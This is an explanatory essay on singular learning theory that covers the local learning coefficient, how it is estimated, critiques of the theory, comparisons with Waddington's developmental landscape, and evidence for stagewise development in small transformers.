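Fₙ(W) = nLₙ(w*) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows

where w* is the best and most degenerate point in the region.

The first term is the total loss over all the samples. The second is a penalty for how precisely the parameters must be set. After n samples, differences in loss much smaller than 1/n have little effect on the posterior, so the parameters that matter are those with loss within about 1/n of the minimum. Their volume is roughly n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ ln n. The multiplicity term reduces the penalty to account for the extra volume of shapes like the cross. It is usually small, since ln ln n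 is only 2.6 at a million samples. The remainder includes the effect of the prior.

In a classical statistical model, each parameter setting gives a different prediction and the loss function curves upwards in every direction. The LLC is then half the number of parameters everywhere, so it cannot favour one solution over another. In a neural network, the LLC varies from place to place. If two solutions have the same loss and LLCs of 5 and 7, then after 1,000 samples the posterior favours the first by roughly a million to one (1,000²).

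### A sudden switch

When the losses differ, the first two terms pull in opposite directions. Suppose region A contains a simple solution with an LLC of 5. Region B contains a more complex one with an LLC of 20, whose loss is lower by 0.05 per sample. Leaving out the smaller terms,

F(A) − F(B) = 0.05n − 15 ln n

With little data, the logarithmic term is larger and A has nearly all the probability. The two terms are equal when 0.05n = 15 ln n, near n = 2,326. At 2,000 samples the odds are still more than a million to one for A. At 2,200 they are about 230 to 1 for A, and at 2,450 about 230 to 1 for B. Adding 250 samples, about a tenth of the data, therefore reverses the odds.

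With a series of such regions, the learner would stay in each for a while and then move quickly to another with lower loss and higher LLC. Hoogland and colleagues, following Watanabe, call this the singular learning process, and it is why they look for stages in training. But the formula does not guarantee visible stages. If a landscape had hundreds of intermediate regions, each improving the loss by less than the one before, the formula would predict hundreds of small switches, and learning would look smooth. Whether a real network learns in a few large steps depends on its landscape and its data.

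Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) see a danger for AI alignment in this tradeoff in *You Are What You Eat*. If developers want the complex solution B, and A is a simpler behaviour that they do not want, a learner with limited data may settle on A even though B fits the data better.

### Estimating the coefficient by noisy sampling

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by wandering around a checkpoint and recording how much the loss rises. The sampler starts at the checkpoint w* and repeats a step that resembles ordinary training:

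w ← w − (h/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √h ξ

The term with ∇L(w) is the usual downhill step on a random batch. The sampler adds a small pull back towards the checkpoint and random noise ξ. It discards the early steps, while the loss is still climbing from its starting value, and averages the loss over the rest. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at the checkpoint)

The simple examples show why this works. If the pull towards the checkpoint is weak, the sampler visits each setting with a frequency proportional to exp(−nβL(w)). For a loss of w², the average loss is then 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. For w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/4.

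The estimate depends on several settings, of which Lau and colleagues found the step size h the most troublesome. If h is too small, the sampler doesn't travel far enough and the estimate comes out low, while if h is too large, sampling becomes numerically unstable and the estimate comes out high or diverges. The pull, whose strength is γ, keeps the sampler near the checkpoint. If it is too weak, the sampler can escape to a region with lower loss, which can make the estimate negative.

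If the pull is too strong, the estimate partly measures curvature, which the true LLC ignores. A direction where the loss is aw² should contribute 1/2 to the estimate for any a, but with the pull it contributes anβ/(2anβ + γ). *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) used nβ = 30 and γ = 300 for large language models. With those values, even a perfect sampler would get only 1/4 from a direction with a = 5, the same as from a quartic direction with no pull.

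The remaining setting is the inverse temperature, β. A larger β keeps the sampler at lower losses. The recommended value in Watanabe's theory is β = 1/ln n. Hoogland and colleagues found that for large datasets this value requires steps so small that the slope overwhelms the noise, so they replaced n with the batch size, which gave an nβ of about 22 for their language model. Urdshals and colleagues also used a different value, and they cite a proof by Zhongtian Chen and Daniel Murfet that the temperature controls the resolution at which the loss landscape is measured. Estimates made at different temperatures may therefore describe the same checkpoint at different levels of detail.

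### Checks against known answers

The main test uses deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the landscape is still highly degenerate because many sets of matrices have the same product. Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the learning coefficient of these networks in 2024. Lau and colleagues randomly generated several hundred such networks, with between about a thousand and 100 million parameters, and their estimates closely matched the formula.

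The comparison was flawed because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all perfect solutions, whereas Lau and colleagues had sampled around randomly chosen perfect solutions, where the true value may be higher. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, corrected this by generating solutions whose exact LLC they could calculate. They tested five samplers, and each gave accurate averages at some step size. The plain sampler described above often diverged at the step sizes where its average was right. A version that adjusts the step for each parameter based on the size of recent slopes was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and kept networks in the correct order more often.

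They also found that the error depends on how degenerate the solution is. The plain sampler's estimates were accurate at less degenerate solutions and too low at more degenerate ones, while the adjusted version's estimates were too high at the less degenerate ones. Checkpoints along an LLC curve may differ in degeneracy, so the error could distort the curve's shape as well as its height. The exact answers at less degenerate solutions come only from networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, because the calculation becomes too slow for larger ones.

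No theorem explains why the sampler works as well as it does. The standard proofs assume that the slope of the loss does not grow too fast far from the minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that this assumption fails for any linear network with more than one layer.

For networks whose exact LLC isn't known, researchers look for indirect confirmation of their estimates. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum, which many researchers expect to favour simpler solutions, all lowered the estimated LLC and raised accuracy on new images.

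Urdshals and colleagues applied the method to much larger models, Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded each model's parameters to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss had risen by 0.5. In theory, a network with a lower LLC should tolerate coarser rounding, because more low-loss volume surrounds it. The LLC estimates matched this prediction, with straight-line fits that accounted for 98 per cent of the variation over selected ranges of checkpoints. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the LLC and the precision a model needs both rise during training, so they would correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated.

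The large models also had much shorter sampling runs. At 100 million parameters, Lau and colleagues ran the sampler for 50,000 steps and discarded the first 90 per cent. For models of a billion parameters or more, Urdshals and colleagues used four runs of 100 steps each, and one estimate for the largest model still took about 3.5 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Lau and colleagues warned that too few steps produce underestimates, so the tests on linear networks do not show that the values for billion-parameter models are accurate. Comparisons between checkpoints of one model are probably more reliable, because the checkpoints share the same settings.

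### Where real training departs from the theory

The LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss, but a checkpoint from the middle of training is not at a minimum, since the loss is still falling. Hoogland and colleagues apply the estimator anyway. They report stable estimates throughout training if the pull towards the checkpoint is strong enough, and note that near the end of training the estimator recovers the coefficient of a nearby minimum. Earlier in training, the estimate still measures how the loss responds to random movement, but Watanabe's theorem can no longer be used to interpret it.

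The theory also describes the limit of infinite data. Dmitry Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, argues that with finite data the errors could be enormous in networks with many parameters. The guarantee also requires exact degeneracy. For example, the loss w⁴ + 0.0001w² has an LLC of 1/2 because the quadratic term dominates close enough to the minimum. But the quartic term dominates wherever |w| is larger than 0.01, and a learner would need something like 100 million samples to notice the difference. With fewer samples, 1/4, the LLC of w⁴ alone, describes the learner's behaviour better. An estimate at a practical temperature may therefore be more useful than the exact coefficient, although the theorem is about the exact one.

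The largest gap is between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. A Bayesian learner weighs all parameter settings at once, so its probability can shift from region A to region B however far apart they are. Gradient descent moves a single point, which can reach B only if the slope and the noise carry it there. The n in the formula is the number of data samples, and the theory gives no way to convert it into training steps.

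Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesise that the solutions gradient descent favours at a given step are those the posterior favours for some number of samples, and that this number grows as training continues. Wang and Murfet (2026) make a similar assumption in *Patterning* and state that it is not a theorem. Some evidence for it comes from earlier work, cited by Hoogland and colleagues, on small autoencoders, which are networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. In that work, both Bayesian learning and gradient descent moved abruptly between ways of encoding the data, with sudden changes in the estimated LLC. These results make it reasonable to look for stages in larger networks, but finding a stage there would not by itself show that the free energy formula explains it.

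### Skalse's criticism

Researchers often describe a network with a low LLC as simple. Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued that this simplicity does not explain why neural networks generalise to new data, contrary to what some early introductions to the theory suggested. A network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, usually classifies new digits correctly, whereas a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points would usually be useless between them. The network can also fit random labels, so it is flexible enough to have learned something useless, and an explanation of generalisation must show why training finds good solutions instead.

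The posterior favours a low LLC, but Skalse objected that nothing in the theory connects a low LLC with a simple function. His example was a polynomial with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

The natural guess from the single data point (1, 1) is the constant function f(x) = 1. Skalse claimed that x⁴ has a lower LLC than the constant because more changes to the parameters leave it unaltered. The example does not quite work, because if either function is the true one and the inputs vary, each of the five coefficients adds 1/2 to the LLC. The two functions therefore tie at 5/2, and the constant has the higher multiplicity.

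The general point survives, and Lau and colleagues built a cleaner example to illustrate it. Their model has a single parameter w between 0 and 1:

f(x) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

Here f₁ is a very simple function that returns its input unchanged, and f₂ is a table of random values. If f₂ is the true function, the loss near w = 0 grows as w¹⁶, so the LLC is 1/16. If f₁ is the true function, the loss near w = 1 is quadratic and the LLC is 1/2. The random table has the lower LLC, so it is "simpler" for this model, though not in any ordinary sense. Lau and colleagues accept that a preference for low LLC cannot by itself explain a preference for simple functions. They suspect that low LLC and simplicity are more closely related in neural networks, whose parameters act more like a program's source code than like a dial between two finished programs.

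Skalse also objected that classical statistics already explains why models generalise when data are unlimited, and that the puzzle is why networks generalise from relatively little data. Another objection was that the theory assumes a smooth loss, which many common networks do not have. Skalse prefers the explanation that far more parameter settings produce simple functions than complex ones, and that gradient descent picks more or less at random among the settings that fit the data. Skalse therefore did not object to treating gradient descent as Bayesian. One commenter replying to Skalse did object, pointing out that networks trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock) sometimes memorise the answers even though they can learn a general rule.

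Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory, thought it came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all. Murfet agreed that it doesn't yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise on real data, which Skalse confirmed was exactly what the criticism was about. The theory reduces that question to why networks have low learning coefficients on such data, which Murfet considered real progress. Murfet also conceded that some introductions had misled readers. Liam Carroll, who wrote one of them, called the polynomial example pathological and expected low LLC and simplicity to go together in practice. Skalse expected the same but insisted that this was an extra assumption.

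The dispute was about generalisation, and Skalse objected less to using the theory to study stages. Murfet wrote that the theory's value at that point lay in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure, and Skalse thought it would probably be useful for that.

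## Does a loss landscape work like Waddington's landscape?

Waddington's drawing and the usual diagram of gradient descent both show a ball going downhill. Singular learning theory offers another quantity to compare with Waddington's landscape, the free energy, which gives a height to whole regions of parameter space. The loss and the free energy match different parts of Waddington's picture.

| Part | Waddington's landscape | Gradient descent | Bayesian learning |
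|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | The state of a cell | The parameters of one network | None: probability spreads over many settings |
| Height | No agreed unit | Loss | Free energy |
| What shapes the surface | Genes and signals | The data and the network's design | The data, the design and the prior |
| Time | The age of the embryo | Training steps | Number of samples |
| Does the surface change? | Yes, as signals change | No, if the data source stays the same | Yes, as samples accumulate |
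| Branching | One valley leads to two cell types | Runs leave one place for different solutions | Two regions have equal free energy |

### Where the pictures match and where they part

Height is the part of Waddington's landscape that best matches a loss landscape. Anyone can compute the loss, and plain gradient descent moves straight down it, so the objection that most gene networks have no height function does not apply. Some of the biologists' other problems remain. Many training programs add momentum, which carries the ball past the bottom of a dip. The noise from random batches also varies from place to place, and in cells, noise that varies this way breaks the link between a valley's depth and the time it takes to escape.

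The ball is a worse match. A cell's state is a set of protein concentrations, which change while the genes stay the same. In Siegal and Bergman's simulated gene networks, the table of connection strengths stayed fixed while an individual developed and changed only over generations of breeding. A neural network's parameters are much more like that table. The network's activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing an input, behave like protein concentrations. In this comparison, training resembles evolution, and development would be what happens inside the network as it processes a sentence. This doesn't rule out the comparison with Waddington, but a prediction about cells does not automatically apply to parameters.

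Many cells in an embryo also move over the same surface at once, so a single embryo can show every valley. A training run follows only one path, so researchers need many runs to find a fork.

The two landscapes differ most in whether their shape changes. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, treat the loss as a potential that encodes the distribution of the data, so the loss landscape stays fixed throughout training if that distribution does. In Waddington's landscape, an outside signal gives many cells a new fate by removing the valley they are in, which cannot happen in a fixed landscape. The closest equivalent to such a signal would be a change of training data partway through training, as when developers fine-tune a finished model on new examples.

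The free energy changes as samples accumulate, but a Bayesian learner responds to the change differently from a cell. In the potential worked through earlier, with *a* = 1, a ball in the left valley stays there until *b* rises past 0.385. A system that always occupied the deepest valley would move to the right valley when *b* rose above 0 and return when *b* fell below 0. Catastrophe theorists call the first behavior the delay convention and the second the Maxwell convention. Cells that stay in the state a signal put them in after the signal ends follow the delay convention, while the Bayesian posterior approximately follows the Maxwell convention. The same prior and data give the same posterior whatever order the data came in, so the posterior cannot reproduce the dependence on history that makes cell fates stable.

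Daniel Murfet, a co-author of the 2025 paper, has a more basic objection to drawings of loss landscapes. He calls pictures of smooth-bottomed valleys "maximally misleading", according to the host's introduction to the podcast episode *Embryology of AI* on The Cognitive Revolution. In a real network, the parameters can move in many directions without changing the loss, and some of those movements alter the internal circuitry. Two networks on the same flat valley floor might therefore behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Waddington's picture doesn't include such differences, since all cells that reach the bottom of the same valley are the same type.

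Plotting a slice of the real landscape does not solve the problem. Hoogland and colleagues point out that a random two-dimensional slice almost always looks like an ordinary bowl, because the curved directions hide the flat ones.

### The quartic minimum

Degeneracy, meaning flat or nearly flat directions, matters in both fields but at different moments. In the earlier example of a valley that splits in two, the floor is degenerate only at the instant of the split, when it becomes quartic and its LLC drops from 1/2 to 1/4. The LLC is 1/2 again on each new floor.

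In singular learning theory, degeneracy is a property of the solution itself and lasts as long as the network stays at that solution. Hoogland and colleagues say that they study how degeneracy changes over a whole stage, whereas the work on bifurcations by Rand, Sáez and others concentrates on the boundaries between stages.

A plateau in the LLC curve is therefore not a sign of a bifurcation. A valley splitting in two would make the LLC dip briefly and then return to its old value. The dip would be far too small to see, because the quartic minimum lowers the LLC by only 0.25, while estimates for one of the paper's transformers had a standard deviation of about 4.2 across seeds. The method detects changes that involve many parameters, and these may be unrelated to bifurcations.

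### Polygons in a toy model

The match between the theory and an actual landscape is closest in a network small enough to solve on paper. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a network that receives six numbers, compresses them into two and tries to reconstruct the six. Researchers at Anthropic had introduced this kind of model in 2022 to study superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Here each input has a single nonzero feature, with a random strength between 0 and 1. The network computes

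f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where *W* is a table with two rows and six columns, *b* is a list of six adjustable numbers called biases, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Each column of *W* is an arrow in the plane that stands for one feature. If two arrows point in similar directions, the network reads some of one feature when only the other is present. A negative bias can cancel small false readings.

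Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons are critical points of the loss. The square's four arrows are at right angles and do not interfere with one another, so the network reproduces four features perfectly and omits the other two. Each omitted feature adds 1/18 (about 0.056) to the loss, so the square has a loss of 0.111. The pentagon has a loss of 0.069, most of it from the one feature it omits. The hexagon represents all six features, and although its arrows are more crowded, its loss is only 0.048.

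For both the hexagon and the pentagon, the exact LLC is half the number of directions that affect the loss. The network has 18 parameters, but rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, so the hexagon has 17 such directions and an LLC of 8.5. At the pentagon, the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its bias can also vary within limits without changing the loss, which leaves 14 directions and an LLC of 7.

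A Bayesian learner should therefore prefer the pentagon when data are scarce and the hexagon when they are plentiful. The free energy formula, with estimates for its smaller terms, predicted the switch at about 600 samples. Chen and colleagues drew parameter settings from the posterior at many sample sizes, using ten datasets for each, and sorted them by shape. The hexagon became the more common shape between 600 and 700 samples, which is good quantitative support for the learning theory. Below about 400 samples, the sorting was too uncertain to test the formula.

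The researchers then trained the same network by gradient descent. The loss fell in steps, with long plateaus at values that matched the polygons and their variants, and the estimated LLC generally rose as the loss fell. Both kinds of learning therefore involve the same set of configurations, but it is much less clear whether they move between them in the same way. The move from pentagon to hexagon, which the Bayesian experiment had confirmed, never appeared in gradient descent. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may be possible but improbable at any given step.

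They proposed a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, whenever gradient descent moves from one critical point to another, a Bayesian learner would make the same move at some sample size. Their analysis supported this for six of the eight moves they listed and was inconclusive for the other two. I don't put much weight on the count, because seven of the eight moves start from some version of the square, where the loss is not smooth enough for Watanabe's formula to apply directly. At the most degenerate points, the LLC estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true LLC, so only their order is meaningful.

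The eight moves form four separate chains, and each state leads to at most one other. One chain ends at a pentagon and another at a plain square, so where a run ended depended on the chain it started in. The chains are like parallel grooves, without the forks that define Waddington's picture. The choice of starting point also helped produce the plateaus. In one set of experiments, Chen and colleagues started each run near a square so that it would pass through high-loss critical points.

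As Chen and colleagues note, work on linear networks going back to 1989 describes gradient descent passing a series of saddles and learning the largest patterns in the data first. The slope is close to zero near each saddle, so learning slows down there. This is enough to explain plateaus followed by sudden drops in the loss, without biology or singular learning theory. In the toy model, singular learning theory adds the exact complexity of the polygons and the sample size at which the posterior switches.

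### The claim of February 2024

In the first version of *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland and colleagues applied the idea to two transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input. The paper claimed evidence for a simple landscape "in the sense of Waddington".

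An appendix made that claim harder to interpret. In the toy model, a milestone is a critical point of the loss, where the network pauses. Larger models do not pass near such points, so milestones in transformers would have to be something else. The language model's loss has no series of plateaus, and its slope never comes close to zero. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Murfet similarly says that clear transitions are expected in small systems, but that nobody expects hundreds of clear steps in the loss curve of a large one.

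The proposed replacement was the "form", which the researchers looked for with a method called essential dynamics. They recorded the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs at every checkpoint, which gave them one very long list of numbers per checkpoint. They then used principal component analysis to find the few directions along which these lists vary most, and plotted the path of training along pairs of those directions.

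The plotted paths had obvious bends. At each point on a path, the researchers drew the circle that fits the curve most closely and traced how its centre moved. Where the centre stopped and reversed, its track formed a sharp point called a cusp, and the path seemed to be swinging around something. If the cusp appeared at the same time and the same coordinates in different plots, they called that point a form, even if the network never reaches it. An appendix illustrated the idea with a quartic minimum, which attracts a ball so weakly at close range that the ball takes a very long time to arrive.

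In essential dynamics plots, the ball stands for the network's behaviour instead of its parameters, which is arguably closer to the state of a cell. But the plots have no height. A form was supposed to organise the path as a critical point would, but without a potential to calculate, there was no way to predict where a form should be.

### Random walks make similar curves

Principal component analysis can also show bends in a path with no destination. Joseph Antognini and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein showed in 2018 that it turns a random walk in a space with very many dimensions into smooth, regular curves. The walk's first component follows half a cycle of a cosine wave over the run. The second follows a full cycle at half the height, and the third follows one and a half cycles at a third of the height. Plotting the first against the second gives a parabola, with a bend halfway through the run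 and a corresponding cusp.

Hoogland and colleagues knew about this problem, so they required a cusp to appear consistently across plots. This only partly solves the problem, because an ideal random walk with evenly spaced checkpoints has a cusp halfway through in both the plot of the first component against the second and the plot of the second against the third. Both cusps are centred on zero. Only the plot of the first against the third, where the path is momentarily straight, shows that the form is false.

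In the transformer experiments, a few components captured about 70 per cent of the variation in the path. This is not impressive, because the first two components of an ideal random walk capture about 76 per cent.

The best evidence for forms was that the researchers could interpret two of them in the language model. One corresponded to predicting that the next token would begin with a space, as it does after a complete word. The other corresponded to the induction pattern, in which the model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. A random walk would probably not bend around anything meaningful. But every point in these plots is a weighted combination of the network's own outputs during training, so a point near the path was likely to resemble some real behaviour of the network. A more convincing test would have been to predict a form from one set of runs and look for it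 in another.

A later version of the paper shows how comparing results with a random walk can be informative. The language model has a list of numbers for each position in the text, and the principal components of these lists also traced the suspicious curves. But the first component accounted for 94.2 per cent of the variation, compared with about 61 per cent for a random walk, so the researchers concluded that the positions lay roughly along a line, possibly a curved one.

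### What the later versions dropped

Essential dynamics soon dropped out of the main argument. The abstract of a workshop version, *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers* by Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, uses only the LLC to identify stages and mentions neither Waddington nor forms. The 2025 journal version does the same when it describes its method. It also cites Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein on the difficulty of studying loss landscapes by reducing their dimensions, which may partly explain why forms disappeared.

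In the 2025 version, Hoogland and colleagues still cite Waddington, alongside Thom, as motivation for the idea that degeneracy governs development, but they no longer present the transformers as evidence for a landscape in his sense. They also became more cautious about degeneracy. In an intermediate title, degeneracy "drives" stagewise development, while the final title joins the two with "and". They call their evidence suggestive and leave the question of cause to future work.

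An appendix to the intermediate version still contained a more ambitious idea. To explain why LLC estimates stay stable far from any minimum of the loss, the researchers wondered whether training has a "stably evolving equilibrium", with the network always at a critical point of a potential other than the loss, and they connected this idea with Waddington. Such a potential would provide the moving surface that an ordinary loss landscape lacks, but someone would first have to specify it.

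### A network whose memories split

A different kind of network resembles Waddington's drawing more closely. *A Waddington landscape for prototype learning in generalized Hopfield networks* describes a network that classifies handwritten digits by comparing each image with 100 stored "memories". Each memory is a 784-pixel image, so the researchers could watch it change. The network multiplies a memory by the input, pixel by pixel, adds up the results and divides the sum by a constant called the temperature. It then raises the result to a power *n* and uses it to weight that memory's votes for one or more digits. Training adjusts both the memories and their votes.

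The power *n* controls how strongly the best match dominates. If one memory matches an image 10 per cent better than another, its influence is 1.3 times as large when *n* = 3 and 17 times as large when *n* = 30. The trained memories are blurred combinations of many digits at low *n*, but most of them look like individual digits from the training set at high *n*.

With *n* = 30, the memories began almost identical and all came to resemble a 1. By about the 900th pass through the data, they had turned into a mixture of digits. Some then became 1s again, while the rest became a mixture of 4, 7 and 9 and divided again. Memories that ended as 3s and 5s were indistinguishable until about pass 1,800. The digits emerged in a similar order from run to run, with 1, 4 and 9 early and 0 and 2 last. When the researchers trained the network only on 1s, 4s and 7s, memories that had not yet settled into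 one digit still passed through a shape that looked like an 8, although the training data contained no 8s.

The biological parts fit much better here. A single network contains many balls, they start out nearly alike, and the mixed states resemble cells that have not yet committed to a fate. The loss as a function of all the parameters is fixed, but the surface for any one memory moves because it depends on the other memories and on the votes, which change throughout training. The researchers compare this to Waddington's second drawing, with its ropes and pegs.

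The researchers also calculated how the number of mixed states depends on *n* in a reduced network with two memories. At high temperatures, there are two possible mixed states when *n* is low, one when it is in an intermediate range, and two again when it is high. Pairs of states appear or vanish through folds, as in the biologists' models. If this carried over to the full network, its starting point should affect the final balance of digits less in the intermediate range, because every memory would pass through the same fork. In simulations with 100 memories, starting near a 1 or near a 7 did strongly affect the final proportions at low and high *n*, and the proportions were balanced in between. However, the researchers fix *n* before training, so the folds separate networks with different settings and don't happen during a run.

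Raising the temperature stopped memories from splitting. The network lost digits in roughly the reverse of the order in which it normally learned them, starting with 0 and 2, then 3 and 8, until only 1 was left. The researchers liken this to cells that stay uncommitted in a dish as long as the right signals are present. They drew that parallel after seeing the result, so it is not a prediction from biology. The order of learning also has a simpler explanation, since digits that look alike are harder to separate and a network can reduce its error by separating the obvious groups first.

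At *n* = 3, the same network trained on the same digits had no clear sequence of splits, and its memories spread towards most of the digits at about the same time. Both cases involved descent on a loss landscape, so descent alone cannot explain the branching valleys.

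## Do transformers develop in stages that the learning coefficient can find?

A network can descend its loss landscape without passing any clear forks, as the generalized Hopfield network did when *n* was low. Its development might still fall into stages. Hoogland and colleagues looked for stages in their two transformers by comparing plateaus in the LLC curve with changes in the networks.

### The two transformers and their stages

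The language model had about 3.4 million parameters and two layers with eight attention heads each. Earlier work had found induction circuits in this design, so the researchers expected them to appear. They trained the model for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of text, with a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens.

The regression model had about 52,000 parameters and was trained for 500,000 steps on an artificial task. Each training sequence contained eight examples, and each example consisted of four random numbers and a weighted sum of those numbers with a little noise added. The four weights were fixed within each sequence but changed between sequences, so the model could predict the sums well only by working out the weights from earlier examples in the same sequence. Always guessing zero would give a mean squared error of 4.125, of which the noise contributes 0.125.

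Hoogland and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the LLC estimates and placed a boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of the training step was zero. Such points are easy to find at a peak or a trough, where the slope changes sign. But if the curve rises, flattens and rises again, the slope may never quite reach zero, so they also had to choose how flat a stretch must be to count. The boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints and the amount of smoothing. Once they had fixed these choices, the procedure needed no further human judgement.

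The table shows the main run of each model. LM stands for the language model and LR for linear regression.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main change in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common runs of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Begins to form the induction circuit |
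| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Completes the circuit and learns in context |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None identified |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learns the best guess that ignores the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns in context |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many weights shrink to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same changes continue and spread to earlier layers |
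| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None identified |

The signs in the LLC column show that only four of the eight boundaries are peaks or troughs. At the other four, the LLC moves in the same direction before and after, so whether they count as boundaries may depend on the chosen tolerance.

### What the networks learned

The language model first learned bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring tokens. At step 900, its predictions came closest to matching how often each token follows another. By then it had become better at completing words that the small vocabulary splits in two, such as "ab/out" and "strugg/le".

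Until step 900 the model made almost no use of token positions. Hoogland and colleagues showed this by setting its position information to zero during testing, which hardly changed the loss before that step but raised it afterwards. During stage LM2 the model improved on common sequences of three and four tokens, such as "P/y/th/on".

The induction circuit needs heads in both layers. First-layer heads attend to the previous token, so each position records what came just before it. Second-layer heads use those records to find the place after an earlier occurrence of the current token, and predict that the same continuation will follow. Two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the previous token during LM3 and LM4, and two second-layer heads learned to find earlier occurrences during LM4. The model then got better at predicting the later pieces of the name "D/urs/ley" once the name had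 appeared. The researchers measured this kind of learning in general by subtracting the loss on the 50th token from the loss on the 500th, and the difference became more negative as the circuit formed.

The regression model also first learned the best prediction that ignores context. The task weights averaged zero, so that prediction was zero, and the model's predictions shrank towards it during LR1. The researchers checked this interpretation with models trained on a limited set of tasks, whose average was not exactly zero. Early in training, those models' predictions were closer to the ones implied by the average task than to zero, so the models had learned something about their data rather than just learning to output small numbers.

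More than four fifths of the regression model's improvement came in LR2, when it learned to use the examples in the sequence. During LR3 and LR4 it kept improving slightly on typical sequences but got worse on inputs much larger than those in its training data. Many weights in its final normalization step, which rescales the network's internal numbers before the output, shrank to zero. As a result, its output came to depend on only a handful of its 64 internal dimensions.

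### How well the boundaries match the changes

The boundary at step 900 has the best support. At that step, the model's bigram predictions were at their best, it began to use token positions, and its scores on longer runs of tokens started to improve. The LLC added information because the language model's boundaries are hard to see in its loss curve. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer language model, which had a boundary at the same step with the same changes.

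This agreement is easy to overestimate. An event placed uniformly at random on a logarithmic scale between steps 100 and 50,000 would fall within 10 per cent of one of the four boundaries about one time in eight. The three changes at step 900 are probably one event, because a model that starts to use more of the text will stop predicting from the last token alone. The tokenizer may have helped to create the boundary. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that its small vocabulary made individual bigrams unusually frequent and the plateau more prominent.

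Repeated runs make it unlikely that the stages are noise. The researchers trained each model with five seeds, which varied the starting parameters and the order of the data. Stages LM1 to LM4 appeared in every language run, including LM3, during which the LLC fell by only 1.57 in the main run. All five regression runs had all five stages, with very little variation. The LLC curve therefore has a reproducible shape, although a smooth process repeated with the same design and similar data would have one too. The researchers also compared the LLC with ordinary measures of curvature in the regression model, and those measures detected only one of the four boundaries between its stages.

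The interpretation of the stages is less certain, because the researchers set the boundaries first and then searched for changes to explain them. Any measure that changes during training must change in some stage, and some of these stages are very long. A change that happens during a stage is therefore much weaker evidence than one that starts at its boundary, and some important changes started well before a boundary. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began reading one another's output during LM2, before the researchers could detect any effect on the model's predictions or attention patterns. In the regression model, normalization weights in some layers began shrinking halfway through LR2. Hoogland and colleagues say only that the stages and the changes "roughly coincided".

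The researchers found no significant change in the final stage of either model. This is a substantial gap for the language model, because its final stage, LM5, took up two thirds of training and lowered the loss by almost as much as LM4. In three of the five language runs, the procedure divided LM5 further, but the LLC estimates were too noisy by then for the researchers to draw conclusions from the extra boundaries.

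The one-layer model's LLC dropped between steps 400 and 900, so the boundary at step 900 was its second. The researchers did not investigate why the LLC dropped. The two-layer model reached the same behavioural milestone while its LLC had temporarily stopped rising. The shape of an LLC curve therefore can't identify what a network is learning, even when two networks learn the same thing from the same kind of data.

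### Stages with a falling coefficient

The LLC should rise when a learner switches from a simple solution to a complex one, as in the earlier example of a Bayesian switch, but it fell in LM3, LR3 and LR4. Over LR3 and LR4 together it fell by 56.4, about a third of its gain in the first two stages.

The loss fell in all three of these stages as well, which makes the problem worse. Treat the start and end of LR4 as two regions, and leave out the smaller terms of the free energy formula as before. Then

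F(start) − F(end) = 0.05n + 44.1 ln n

Both terms are positive for any n above 1, so no amount of data should make the learner prefer the starting region. The omitted terms could matter when data are scarce, but the tradeoff between accuracy and complexity cannot explain why training visits the more complex and less accurate region first. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal Bayesian learner would not be expected to settle there first, and they call a full account of these stages an open problem.

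Gradient descent can behave this way more easily, because it can only reach solutions near its current path and so might find a complicated solution before drifting towards a simpler one. In grokking, for example, a network memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. But this explanation depends on how gradient descent moves, which the free energy formula does not describe.

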